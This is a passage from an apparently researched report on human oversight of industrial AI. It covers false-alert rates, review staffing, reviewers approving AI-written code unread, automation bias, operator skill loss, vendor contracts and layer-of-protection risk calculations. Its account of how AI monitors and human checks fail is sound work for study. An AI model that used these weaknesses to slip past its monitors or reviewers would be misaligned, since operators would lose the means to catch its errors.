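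The total review time depends heavily on how the team organises the work. exida gives the example of a plant with 10,000 configured alarms, which would take 50 to 100 days to review at the common rate. But 4,000 of those alarms are disabled, and another 3,000 are diagnostic messages that the team can settle with one rule. Many of the remaining 3,000 belong to two identical production lines, so the team can copy its decisions from one line to the other. Together, these reductions bring the review down to ten days. In the real projects that exida lists, teams covered between 427 and 2,919 alarms a day, though these counts appear to include alarms that were disabled or covered by a rule.

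Similar savings should be possible with AI monitors. If the company with 2,400 drift tests treated each as a separate alarm, its team would need 16 days of meetings. But the tests are nearly all alike, so a few rules could cover most of them. For example, one rule could be that drift in a temperature sensor always triggers a calibration job.

*How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) gives a rare estimate of what such a program costs. For a hypothetical company with three similar plants and about 4,500 alarms at each, Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the committee behind ISA-18.2, estimate $150,000 to $200,000, or $11 to $15 per alarm. This excludes travel and employees' time, although the plan involves training at all three plants, workshops and a regular meeting of the alarm team.

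Dunn and Sands estimate that better alarms would save an imaginary company about $4.5 million, roughly 20 times the external cost. They assume that the company loses $6.4 million through shutdowns, poor-quality product and incidents that operators could have prevented, and that better alarms would prevent 70 per cent of this loss. They consider 70 per cent a reasonable target but give no measurements to support it. ABB reports that at a real gas plant in Egypt, alarms fell from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year, saving an estimated $2 million annually. ABB led that project and sells such work, and other improvements at the plant may have contributed.

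Removing alarms is also risky. One of the two writers worked at a company that had reportable incidents after a well-known contractor "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". A team that cuts AI alerts to reduce its workload could make the same mistake, especially if it removes alerts for faults so rare that nobody on the team has seen one.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

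A model can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare. Suppose a plant checks 500 machines once a day, and each machine develops a fault once in 1,000 days on average. The model detects 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alert on 1 per cent of healthy machines.

On an average day, half a machine has a new fault, and the model detects 0.45 of them. It also raises a false alert on 1 per cent of the other 499.5 machines, which is about five. That makes 5.4 alerts a day, of which 8 per cent are real. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is:

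p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate (the chance that a given machine has a fault at a given check), d is the share of faults the model detects, and f is the false-alert rate. If a technician needs 30 minutes to investigate each alert, the work takes 2.7 hours a day, or about six hours for each fault found. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Alerts a day | Share real | Hours of work a day | Hours per fault found |
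|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 8% | 2.7 | 6 |
| Model detects 99% of faults | 5.5 | 9% | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| False-alert rate of 0.1% | 0.9 | 47% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faults ten times rarer | 5.0 | 0.9% | 2.5 | 56 |
| Hourly checks instead of daily | 120 | 0.4% | 60 | 134 |

Better detection hardly changes the workload, but a lower false-alert rate cuts it by more than four-fifths. The last row assumes that every check has the same 1 per cent chance of a false alert and that a technician investigates each alert separately. In practice, a faulty sensor would set off several alerts in a row, and one visit could clear them all. Even so, a company that switches from daily to hourly checks will probably have to adjust the alert threshold.

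Six hours of a technician's time is worth spending to prevent a generator failure, but not to save a £40 fan. The harm done by long runs of false alerts is harder to estimate. In the original example, there is an 18 per cent chance that the next 20 alerts will all be false, and after a month or two of false alerts, a technician may well start treating a real one as the boiler operator did. If technicians wrongly dismiss one real alert in five, the plant catches only 72 per cent of its faults instead of 90.

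Reviewing alerts also does not catch the faults that the model misses, because those faults produce no alert. The model in the example misses about 18 a year. To find them, somebody would have to inspect machines that the model has not flagged.

### One post, five employees

The wage cost of review depends mostly on whether alerts can wait. The 2.7 hours a day in the example add up to about 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one employee's working time. Alerts arrive unevenly, and about one day in 20 would bring ten or more, which would take at least five hours to review. A maintenance team can leave some of that work until the next day.

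If somebody has to respond within minutes at any hour, the company has to staff a post around the clock, or 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 4.2 people, or about five after allowing for holidays, sickness and training. At £60,000 a year per employee, including the employer's costs, the post costs £300,000 a year however few alerts there are. That is about five times the saving in the earlier example of a building that could cut its cooling costs by £45,000 to £65,000 a year. Such a building can afford oversight only if it falls back automatically to the old controller and existing staff respond to alerts alongside their other work.

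Many plants already have operators on duty day and night, so extra oversight adds little cost if those operators have time to spare. If they already get nearly one alarm every ten minutes, the extra oversight is not free, though managers may regard it that way. The plant must either add another post or accept that the operators will look at some things less carefully.

A company can spread the cost of a post over many machines, and self-driving cars provide the clearest published ratio. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. If all 70 posts run around the clock, Waymo needs about 350 people, or one for every eight or nine vehicles. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride uses less than two minutes of an agent's time on average, including the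 time agents spend waiting.

These agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and the software can accept or reject their answers. They do not watch the cars, so the ratio shows the staffing needed to answer requests. Continuous supervision would need far more people. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, although they have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty and about 5,000 employees.

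The ratio of 43 machines per person does not show how busy the agents are. In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, another company can't work out whether the same ratio would be safe for its own equipment. Review that starts only when a machine requests help also misses errors the machine doesn't detect. A car that assigns high confidence to a wrong decision sends no request, just as a maintenance model sends no alert for a fault it has missed.

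### When AI doubled the work to be reviewed

Software development offers unusually good records of what people do when an AI gives them more to review. Programmers submit each proposed change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

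The company reached its target in the tenth month. Because it also had more developers by then, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

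People reviewed more, although the percentages make it look as though they reviewed less. The table converts the percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with written comments grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer therefore gave about as much careful attention as before, and most of the extra work went through with a quick approval or no human review. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion.

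Quality did not visibly drop as a result. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost reviews may have been catching very little, or the damage may take longer to appear or take forms that the study did not measure. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and conclude only that there was no sudden fall in quality. The study also covers a single company with generous AI budgets, and developers chose when to start using the tools.

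The finding about attention probably applies more widely than the finding about quality. If an AI triples the number of maintenance plans or controller settings that engineers have to approve, they will be under the same pressure to approve without reading. But a software company can reverse a bad change in minutes, while some of the errors in these plans and settings will break equipment.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

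People are bad at watching for rare events, and they get worse quickly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent after that.

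People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can take as long as they like. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. They gave up searching too soon because they had seen so many pictures without a tool.

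As an industrial AI improves, checking all its outputs takes more human time per error caught, even if the reviewer stays equally alert. Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, and a reviewer spends a minute on each of 10,000 outputs and catches 70 of the 100 errors. The review takes 167 hours, or 2.4 hours per error caught. If engineers improve the AI until only ten outputs are wrong, the reviewer still needs 167 hours but, at the same catch rate, finds only seven errors, which is about 24 hours for each.

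The reviewer will also overrule some correct outputs. Overruling just 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs would add 99 errors, more than the 70 the reviewer removes. In the Siemens experiment, inspectors who saw only the AI's score overruled 6.5 per cent of its correct outputs. Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are much more harmful than the ones it adds. It may be worth scrapping 99 sound parts to stop 70 cracked ones, but 99 needless shutdowns of a chemical plant would probably be too many.

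Shorter shifts help with fatigue but require more staff. European aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. A plant using the same pattern would need three people for every two screens. A post staffed around the clock would then need seven or eight employees instead of five, unless they could do other useful work during the breaks.

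### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found both errors in a simulated flying task. Some participants had only the gauges, which were always right, and others also had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no alert for an event, participants with the computer missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When the computer made a recommendation that the gauges showed was wrong, participants followed it 65 per cent of the time.

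The participants were students, but experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

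Automation bias is most dangerous where a company counts the reviewer as an independent safeguard. An inspector who sees the AI's answer first will miss more of the faults that the AI missed. If the AI misses 10 per cent of faults and an inspector working alone misses 20 per cent, a safety case that multiplies the two to get 2 per cent will therefore understate how many faults get past both. In the flying task, the miss rate rose from 3 to 41 per cent when the computer gave no alert. A company can keep the two judgements more independent by having the inspector decide before seeing the AI's output, but this gives up any time that the AI would have saved.

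### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding people often made the results worse than the AI's alone.

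Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, which involved sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

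The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss in performance in tasks where people chose between options, as they do in most industrial review, and did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as text. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating things. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average, which fits the mixed results of the experiments on explanations.

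This is a strong argument against assuming that a human reviewer always adds accuracy, but a weaker one against human oversight as a whole. Most of the experiments measured average performance, and a plant may accept a lower average if the reviewer prevents the one error that would rupture a vessel. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. A person can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The meta-analysis tests the last. An operator who switches to manual control when a sensor fails could be very valuable without meeting that standard, provided the operator has kept the skill to run the plant.

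The experiments also used AI from before mid-2023, and current models are much better at many tasks. If people have not improved as fast, there are now more tasks where the AI alone is better and human corrections do more harm than good. People keep an advantage where they can notice something the AI cannot, such as an unusual smell near a pump. A company can use that advantage by having people check for such signs instead of repeating the AI's analysis.

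### Errors that reviewers add

Human reviewers can also introduce errors. According to the Markey report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that in a recent incident a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. All the companies had assured the senator that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said that its software can reject suggestions, but it did not do so in this case.

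The senator's office raises the possibility that the operator was unfamiliar with American traffic law or saw a delayed picture, but offers no evidence for either. The companies that disclosed their typical one-way delays reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A single incident can't show whether remote assistance prevents more errors than it causes, and the companies have not published the number of interventions needed to work that out. But the incident does show that engineers have to check a person's instructions against the same safety limits as the AI's. In a plant, a runtime monitor should therefore stay active when an operator overrides the AI, with a separate and deliberate procedure for the rare cases where the monitor is wrong.

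Few companies know their reviewers' catch rate, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. A company can measure it by planting known errors in the work, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 56 and 81 per cent. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should keep reviewers searching for longer. Somebody has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them, so for an AI that controls equipment directly, the company would have to run the test on a simulator or on recorded data.

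## What must change in the organisation?

Monitors, explanation tools and reviewers reduce risk only if somebody is responsible for each and has the power to act. That responsibility usually spans several existing jobs, because the people who understand the equipment, the model and the network tend to work in different departments.

### How managers divide the work

For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Salgado-Criado interviewed ten managers in Spain for about an hour each. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers that used AI for tasks such as setting fares and assessing financial risk. Salgado-Criado also spoke to a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers think about oversight than of what a factory needs.

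Like Manheim and Homewood, Salgado-Criado separates control from oversight, but bases the distinction on position in the organisation. Control includes everyone who directly influences the operation, even an operator who only accepts or rejects AI recommendations. An overseer watches the whole arrangement from outside and can change it or shut it down. Somebody other than the operator, such as the production manager, therefore has to check how well the operator and the AI perform together. If nobody at that level does, the job falls to senior management or a regulator, who may act too late.

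The managers' answers fell into five groups, which the table applies to a plant.

| Dimension | What the managers considered | A plant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | The harm a decision can do, alone or added to others, and whether anyone can reverse it | Would a wrong setting waste steam or rupture a vessel? |
| Goals | Business, technical, legal and ethical aims, which may conflict | Who chooses between output and wear on the equipment? |
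| Complexity | The speed and number of decisions, and how much people can see and influence | Can anyone follow the AI's changes as they happen? |
| Skills | Knowledge of the business and the model, judgement, independence, resilience to stress | Does the overseer understand both the process and the model? |
| Culture and accountability | Attitudes to risk, incentives, who answers for the results | Does stopping the AI cost the operator a bonus? |

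A retailer's pricing model maximised profit margins, but store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so the overseer had to be able to change the model's priorities. Managers also tended to examine many individual decisions at first, then move to summary figures once a model seemed reliable. This saves time, but nobody may be looking closely when the model gets worse.

### The overseer's job

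The workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on AI grading show how easily a company can make the overseer's job unworkable. Participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves, because that was the job they knew. They later judged this inefficient, and said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the work at the weekend.

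One participant had a better experience by focusing on students whom the AI might wrongly fail. The groups then designed screens that showed these borderline cases first. They also wanted feedback on what their corrections had achieved. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged people to check every one. A maintenance planner's screen could follow the same design, but an operator who supervises a valve still needs direct control of it.

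Participants were free to choose their own method, but this did not help much because they were unsure which decisions were theirs. A company should therefore write down what the overseer checks, what can be left unchecked and when to intervene. Faas and colleagues also suggest combining dull oversight with other tasks. Their twelve participants were mostly students and young researchers who tried the job once, so the workshops can't show how people feel after a year in the job, when boredom would probably be worse.

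### Retraining one model

Suppose a plant uses a vendor's model to predict pump failures, then starts making a thicker product. The pumps run hotter, and the model raises false alerts until somebody retrains it. The table shows how the retraining passes from person to person. The hours and waits are assumptions, which a company could replace with figures from its own records.

| Person | Task | Wait before starting | Work |
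|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Notices that the alerts follow the thicker product | – | 1 hour |
| Maintenance planner | Compares the alerts with what technicians found | 5 days | 4 hours |
| Data scientist | Confirms the cause and selects healthy data | 5 days | 16 hours |
| Vendor | Retrains and tests the model | 10 days | 16 hours |
| Cybersecurity team | Checks the new software and how it will be installed | 5 days | 4 hours |
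| Process-safety engineer | Checks the alert limits and any safeguard that relies on them | 5 days | 7 hours |

The job takes 48 hours of work, or six working days, but waiting adds another 30 days. If everyone worked twice as fast, the total would fall from 36 days to 33. Halving the waits would cut it to 21. Having the cybersecurity team and the safety engineer review the model at the same time would save more than a week. Until the job is done, operators keep receiving false alerts and may learn to dismiss real ones.

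Handovers can also lose information. The operator knows that the alerts occur when the plant makes the thicker product. If the planner reports only "too many false alerts", the data scientist may raise the alert limit instead of retraining the model, and the plant will then miss real faults when it makes the thinner product.

The monitor around the model is even easier to neglect. Engineers chose its 6°C limit for the old model, so somebody has to reset it for the new one. The data scientist may think the limit is part of the operators' alarm system, while the operators may think the vendor set it, although the vendor supplied only the model. If the limit is now too wide, the monitor will raise no alerts, and people rarely complain about getting too few.

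The company can avoid this by giving the monitor one named owner, with authority to pause the model. Once a week, the owner could replay a recording of a known bearing failure and check that the alert reaches the planner. At 15 minutes per check, this test takes 13 hours a year.

Salgado-Criado recommends involving analysts and line managers in maintaining an AI system, including its alerts and manuals. A July 2026 column in Business Standard describes a similar arrangement at ACG, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, where operators use a model's recommended machine settings and refine the model according to the results. This removes a handover, because the people who notice a problem help to correct it. But it also makes them less independent judges of the model, so somebody else should test it occasionally.

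### What to settle with the vendor

The vendor accounts for a third of the waiting in the example. A vendor that updates its model remotely could also change the plant's alerts overnight. The company should settle who controls these changes before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

The company needs to be able to read the model's inputs, outputs and version history without the vendor's help. Otherwise, after an accident, the vendor, which may be liable, would hold the only evidence of what the model did. The vendor may object that a competitor could use the records to train an imitation. A confidentiality clause can address that concern, as long as accident investigators still get access.

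Vendors should announce a model change early enough for the plant to finish its own checks before the change takes effect. In the example, the cybersecurity and safety reviews take more than 11 working days when done one after the other, so with a week's notice the new version would go into service before the plant had finished reviewing it. Vendors can fairly reply that supporting old versions costs money and that delaying a security fix leaves the plant exposed. The contract could let urgent security fixes through quickly but require the plant's approval for changes in how the model behaves.

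The plant must also be able to switch off the AI without losing the software around it. If one licence covers both the fault predictions and the control-room screens, operators who distrust the predictions may be unable to turn them off without losing the screens. The switch should work without a connection to the vendor, and operators should use it in drills, since they may otherwise discover in an emergency that it doesn't work.

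### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching for failures and taking over when one happens. People are bad at keeping watch, as Mackworth's clock experiment had shown, so plants need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

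Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to take over manually. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target. After years of only watching, a once-experienced operator may overcorrect too, and struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the corrections.

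Operators who take over suddenly also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which is impossible in an emergency. An operator taking over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely get to intervene. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model of automated checking. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors, so a company that minimises its costs pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, a company with the best checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the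 checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 per cent.

These results are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that even careful managers may let skills decline. A company can prevent this by setting a minimum catch rate for people working without the checker. In the same illustration, a 50 per cent minimum adds about 15 per cent to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

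Operators should practise more than following procedures. Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for situations the instructions do not cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response, similarly argues that variation in how people work is an asset, although specialists often treat it as a liability.

### Has anyone measured the loss of skill?

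The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. That is a fall of about a fifth, though AI use may not have caused all of it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

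Plants have relevant experience with advanced process control, software that uses a model of the process to adjust several settings at once. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* discusses research that supported a long-held suspicion that operators were losing practice. According to Control Global, some companies found staff noticeably less adept at running crude-oil towers when the software was offline, and younger operators had never worked without it. This evidence is closer to industrial AI than the colonoscopy evidence is, but it doesn't include a measure of skill loss that a company could use in a safety calculation.

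*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of business leaders already saw skills declining. That shows concern, but managers may not know how well their staff would cope without AI. A plant can find out by testing operators on the same simulated faults every year, with the AI switched off.

How people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it. In the experiment in *Borrowed or kept?*, researchers told some participants to adopt an AI's output. Twenty minutes later, without the AI, these participants reasoned worse than people who had never used it. Participants who had to commit to their own position first did not reason worse. The experiment used a single writing session, so it does not show lasting skill loss.

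### What practice costs

The practice that takes the least time is part of ordinary work. Singh and colleagues note that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. A plant could ask technicians to write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's. At two minutes per diagnosis and 5.4 alerts a day, as in the earlier example of 500 machines, this would take about 66 hours a year.

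Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The company in the earlier cooling example saves £140,000 a year with a cautious AI. If operators took over for half an hour in every eight-hour shift and the savings stopped during that time, practice would cost £8,750 a year. But equipment can take time to settle after a handover, and Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours from their building trials. If the savings also stopped for two hours after each session, the cost would rise to £43,750.

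Longer, less frequent sessions would be cheaper. If five operators ran the cooling by hand for one full shift a month each, they would each get 96 hours of practice a year, compared with about 110 from the half-hour sessions. Even with two hours of settling after each shift, this would cost less than £10,000. But skills would have longer to fade between sessions. Neither cost estimate includes the damage an out-of-practice operator might do, which could rule out practising on dangerous equipment.

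A simulator avoids that danger. Suppose one costs £150,000, lasts ten years and needs £15,000 of work a year to keep it matched to the plant. Giving each of five operators four days of individual training with an instructor would add about £11,000 a year in wages. The total, £41,000 a year, is nearly 14 per cent of the £300,000 that a round-the-clock post costs. A larger plant could share the simulator among many posts. A company that has built a simulator to train its AI, as in Yokkaichi, may be able to reuse it for operators, but only if it reproduces faults as well as normal running.

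Bainbridge points out that a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge prefers automatic shutdown, which would make most of this training unnecessary.

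Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Hours alone don't show that somebody can still work without automation. Reactor operators also have to pass an annual operating test.

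A company must start training its staff before the AI fails. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. The company must therefore start with 37 per cent more skill than its minimum, so that three periods of loss don't take it below that minimum before the training helps (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1).

Some of the money spent on practice will benefit other employers, because trained operators can leave. Singh and colleagues argue that this can discourage companies from investing in skills, but also that workers prefer jobs that build their skills. Letting operators practise may therefore help a plant recruit and keep good ones.

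### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's industrial example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

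The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 illustrates both Elish's and Bainbridge's arguments. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft had to fly by hand. One raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped the stall warning, so lowering the nose, the right response, set the warning off again. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

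Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

Elish still accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way. All the managers in Salgado-Criado's study assigned oversight to a person, mainly for this reason. Salgado-Criado points out that when a lift injures passengers, the manufacturer or maintenance company may be responsible even though no person made the decision. A plant can therefore have clear accountability without pretending that an operator was in control.

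The responsible person should have power over the system. For the pump model, this could be the production manager, who can pay for retraining, refuse a vendor's update and switch the model off. The night-shift operator can be responsible for following the agreed procedure, but not for an alert limit that somebody else set.

Operators also need protection if they stop the AI and it turns out to have been working properly. If they can lose a bonus for stopping it needlessly and be blamed for an accident if they stop it too late, they risk a penalty whether they act or wait. Managers should judge either decision by what the operator could see at the time.

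## How much risk do the layers remove, and how much do they add?

The process industry has a standard way of estimating how much safer its safeguards make a plant. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with how often a hazard arises, then multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100:

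0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

The estimated rate is one accident per 10,000 years. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so a difference between 10,000 and 20,000 years means little.

A safeguard counts only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the accident. It must also be fast and strong enough to stop the accident, and the company must maintain it, prove its failure rate and audit it. Many oversight layers do not meet these conditions. A dashboard cannot stop an accident by itself, and a drift test that needs five days of readings is too slow to help when pressure is rising. Such layers can still reduce risk by making the AI's errors rarer, which lowers the first number in the calculation.

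Installing an AI controller may make dangerous pressure rises more frequent. If they happen once in two years instead of once in ten, the plant with the same two safeguards would have one accident per 2,000 years. Adding an independent runtime monitor that fails 1 time in 10 reduces this to one per 20,000 years. The monitor cuts the risk tenfold, but the AI had raised it fivefold, so the plant is only twice as safe as it was before the AI was installed.

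### How much an operator's response counts for

HSE gives 1 failure in 10 demands as typical for an operator's action, and 1 in 100 as the best achievable. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies count no risk reduction from operators' responses to alarms, while others assume that these responses cut risk by a factor of 100.

Bridges and Clark expect a person to fail about 1 time in 20 when everything that affects performance is as good as possible, and they normally round this up to 1 in 10. If the person fails 1 time in 20, the sensor 1 in 50 and the alarm 1 in 100, the whole response fails about 8 per cent of the time. To claim 1 failure in 100, the company would need a better sensor and alarm as well as a nearly perfect operator.

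The operator also needs enough time. Suppose the vessel would burst 20 minutes after the pressure starts to rise. If the operator takes 5 minutes to notice, 8 to find the cause, 2 to decide and 10 to close a valve, the response takes 25 minutes, which is too long to earn any credit. Bridges and Clark want these times checked in the field, because some manual valves take several people more than an hour to close.

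They assume that an operator will certainly fail if the response is not in the written procedures, not covered in initial training, or not practised often enough. A company that relies on drills as evidence should have each operator practise about once a year. It would still take 29 drills without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that operators fail less than 1 time in 10, and about 300 to show that they fail less than 1 time in 100. Poor conditions can quickly eliminate the safety margin. Bridges and Clark estimate that fatigue can raise error rates by a factor of up to 20, and a poor control-room display by a factor of 10 or more.

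An alarm that counts as a safeguard therefore costs more than an ordinary one. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls these "highly managed alarms" and says they need more administration and documentation. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether companies do enough to make sure the operator's response really works 90 per cent of the time.

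The rule on independence is particularly strict for people. If one member of a team makes a mistake that could start an accident, Bridges and Clark normally give no credit for anyone else on the team catching it. They extend this to supervisors, and usually to maintenance staff, because people who work together come to trust each other. An engineer who approves an AI's recommendation and a colleague who countersigns it would therefore not count as two layers. An operator who relies on the AI for alarms would not count as a safeguard against the AI's errors. Even if the alarms came from elsewhere, automation bias would weaken the operator's check.

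The AI itself is a poor safety layer if nobody can prove its failure rate. CISA and its partners go further for large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the failure rates gives the combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Two monitors that each fail 1 per cent of the time would then fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. But the same power cut, software bug or badly trained technician can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

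The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto choice, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each of two monitors fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first part is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both monitors fail separately. If q is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, the result is 0.1 per cent plus 0.008 per cent, or about 0.11 per cent. This is about 11 times the 0.01 per cent found by multiplying q by itself.

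A third identical monitor would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The chance that all three fail would still be 0.10 per cent. Reducing β from 10 to 2 per cent, for example by using different sensors and power supplies, would cut the chance that both monitors in a pair fail to 0.03 per cent. A company with two monitors should therefore usually make them more different before it buys a third.

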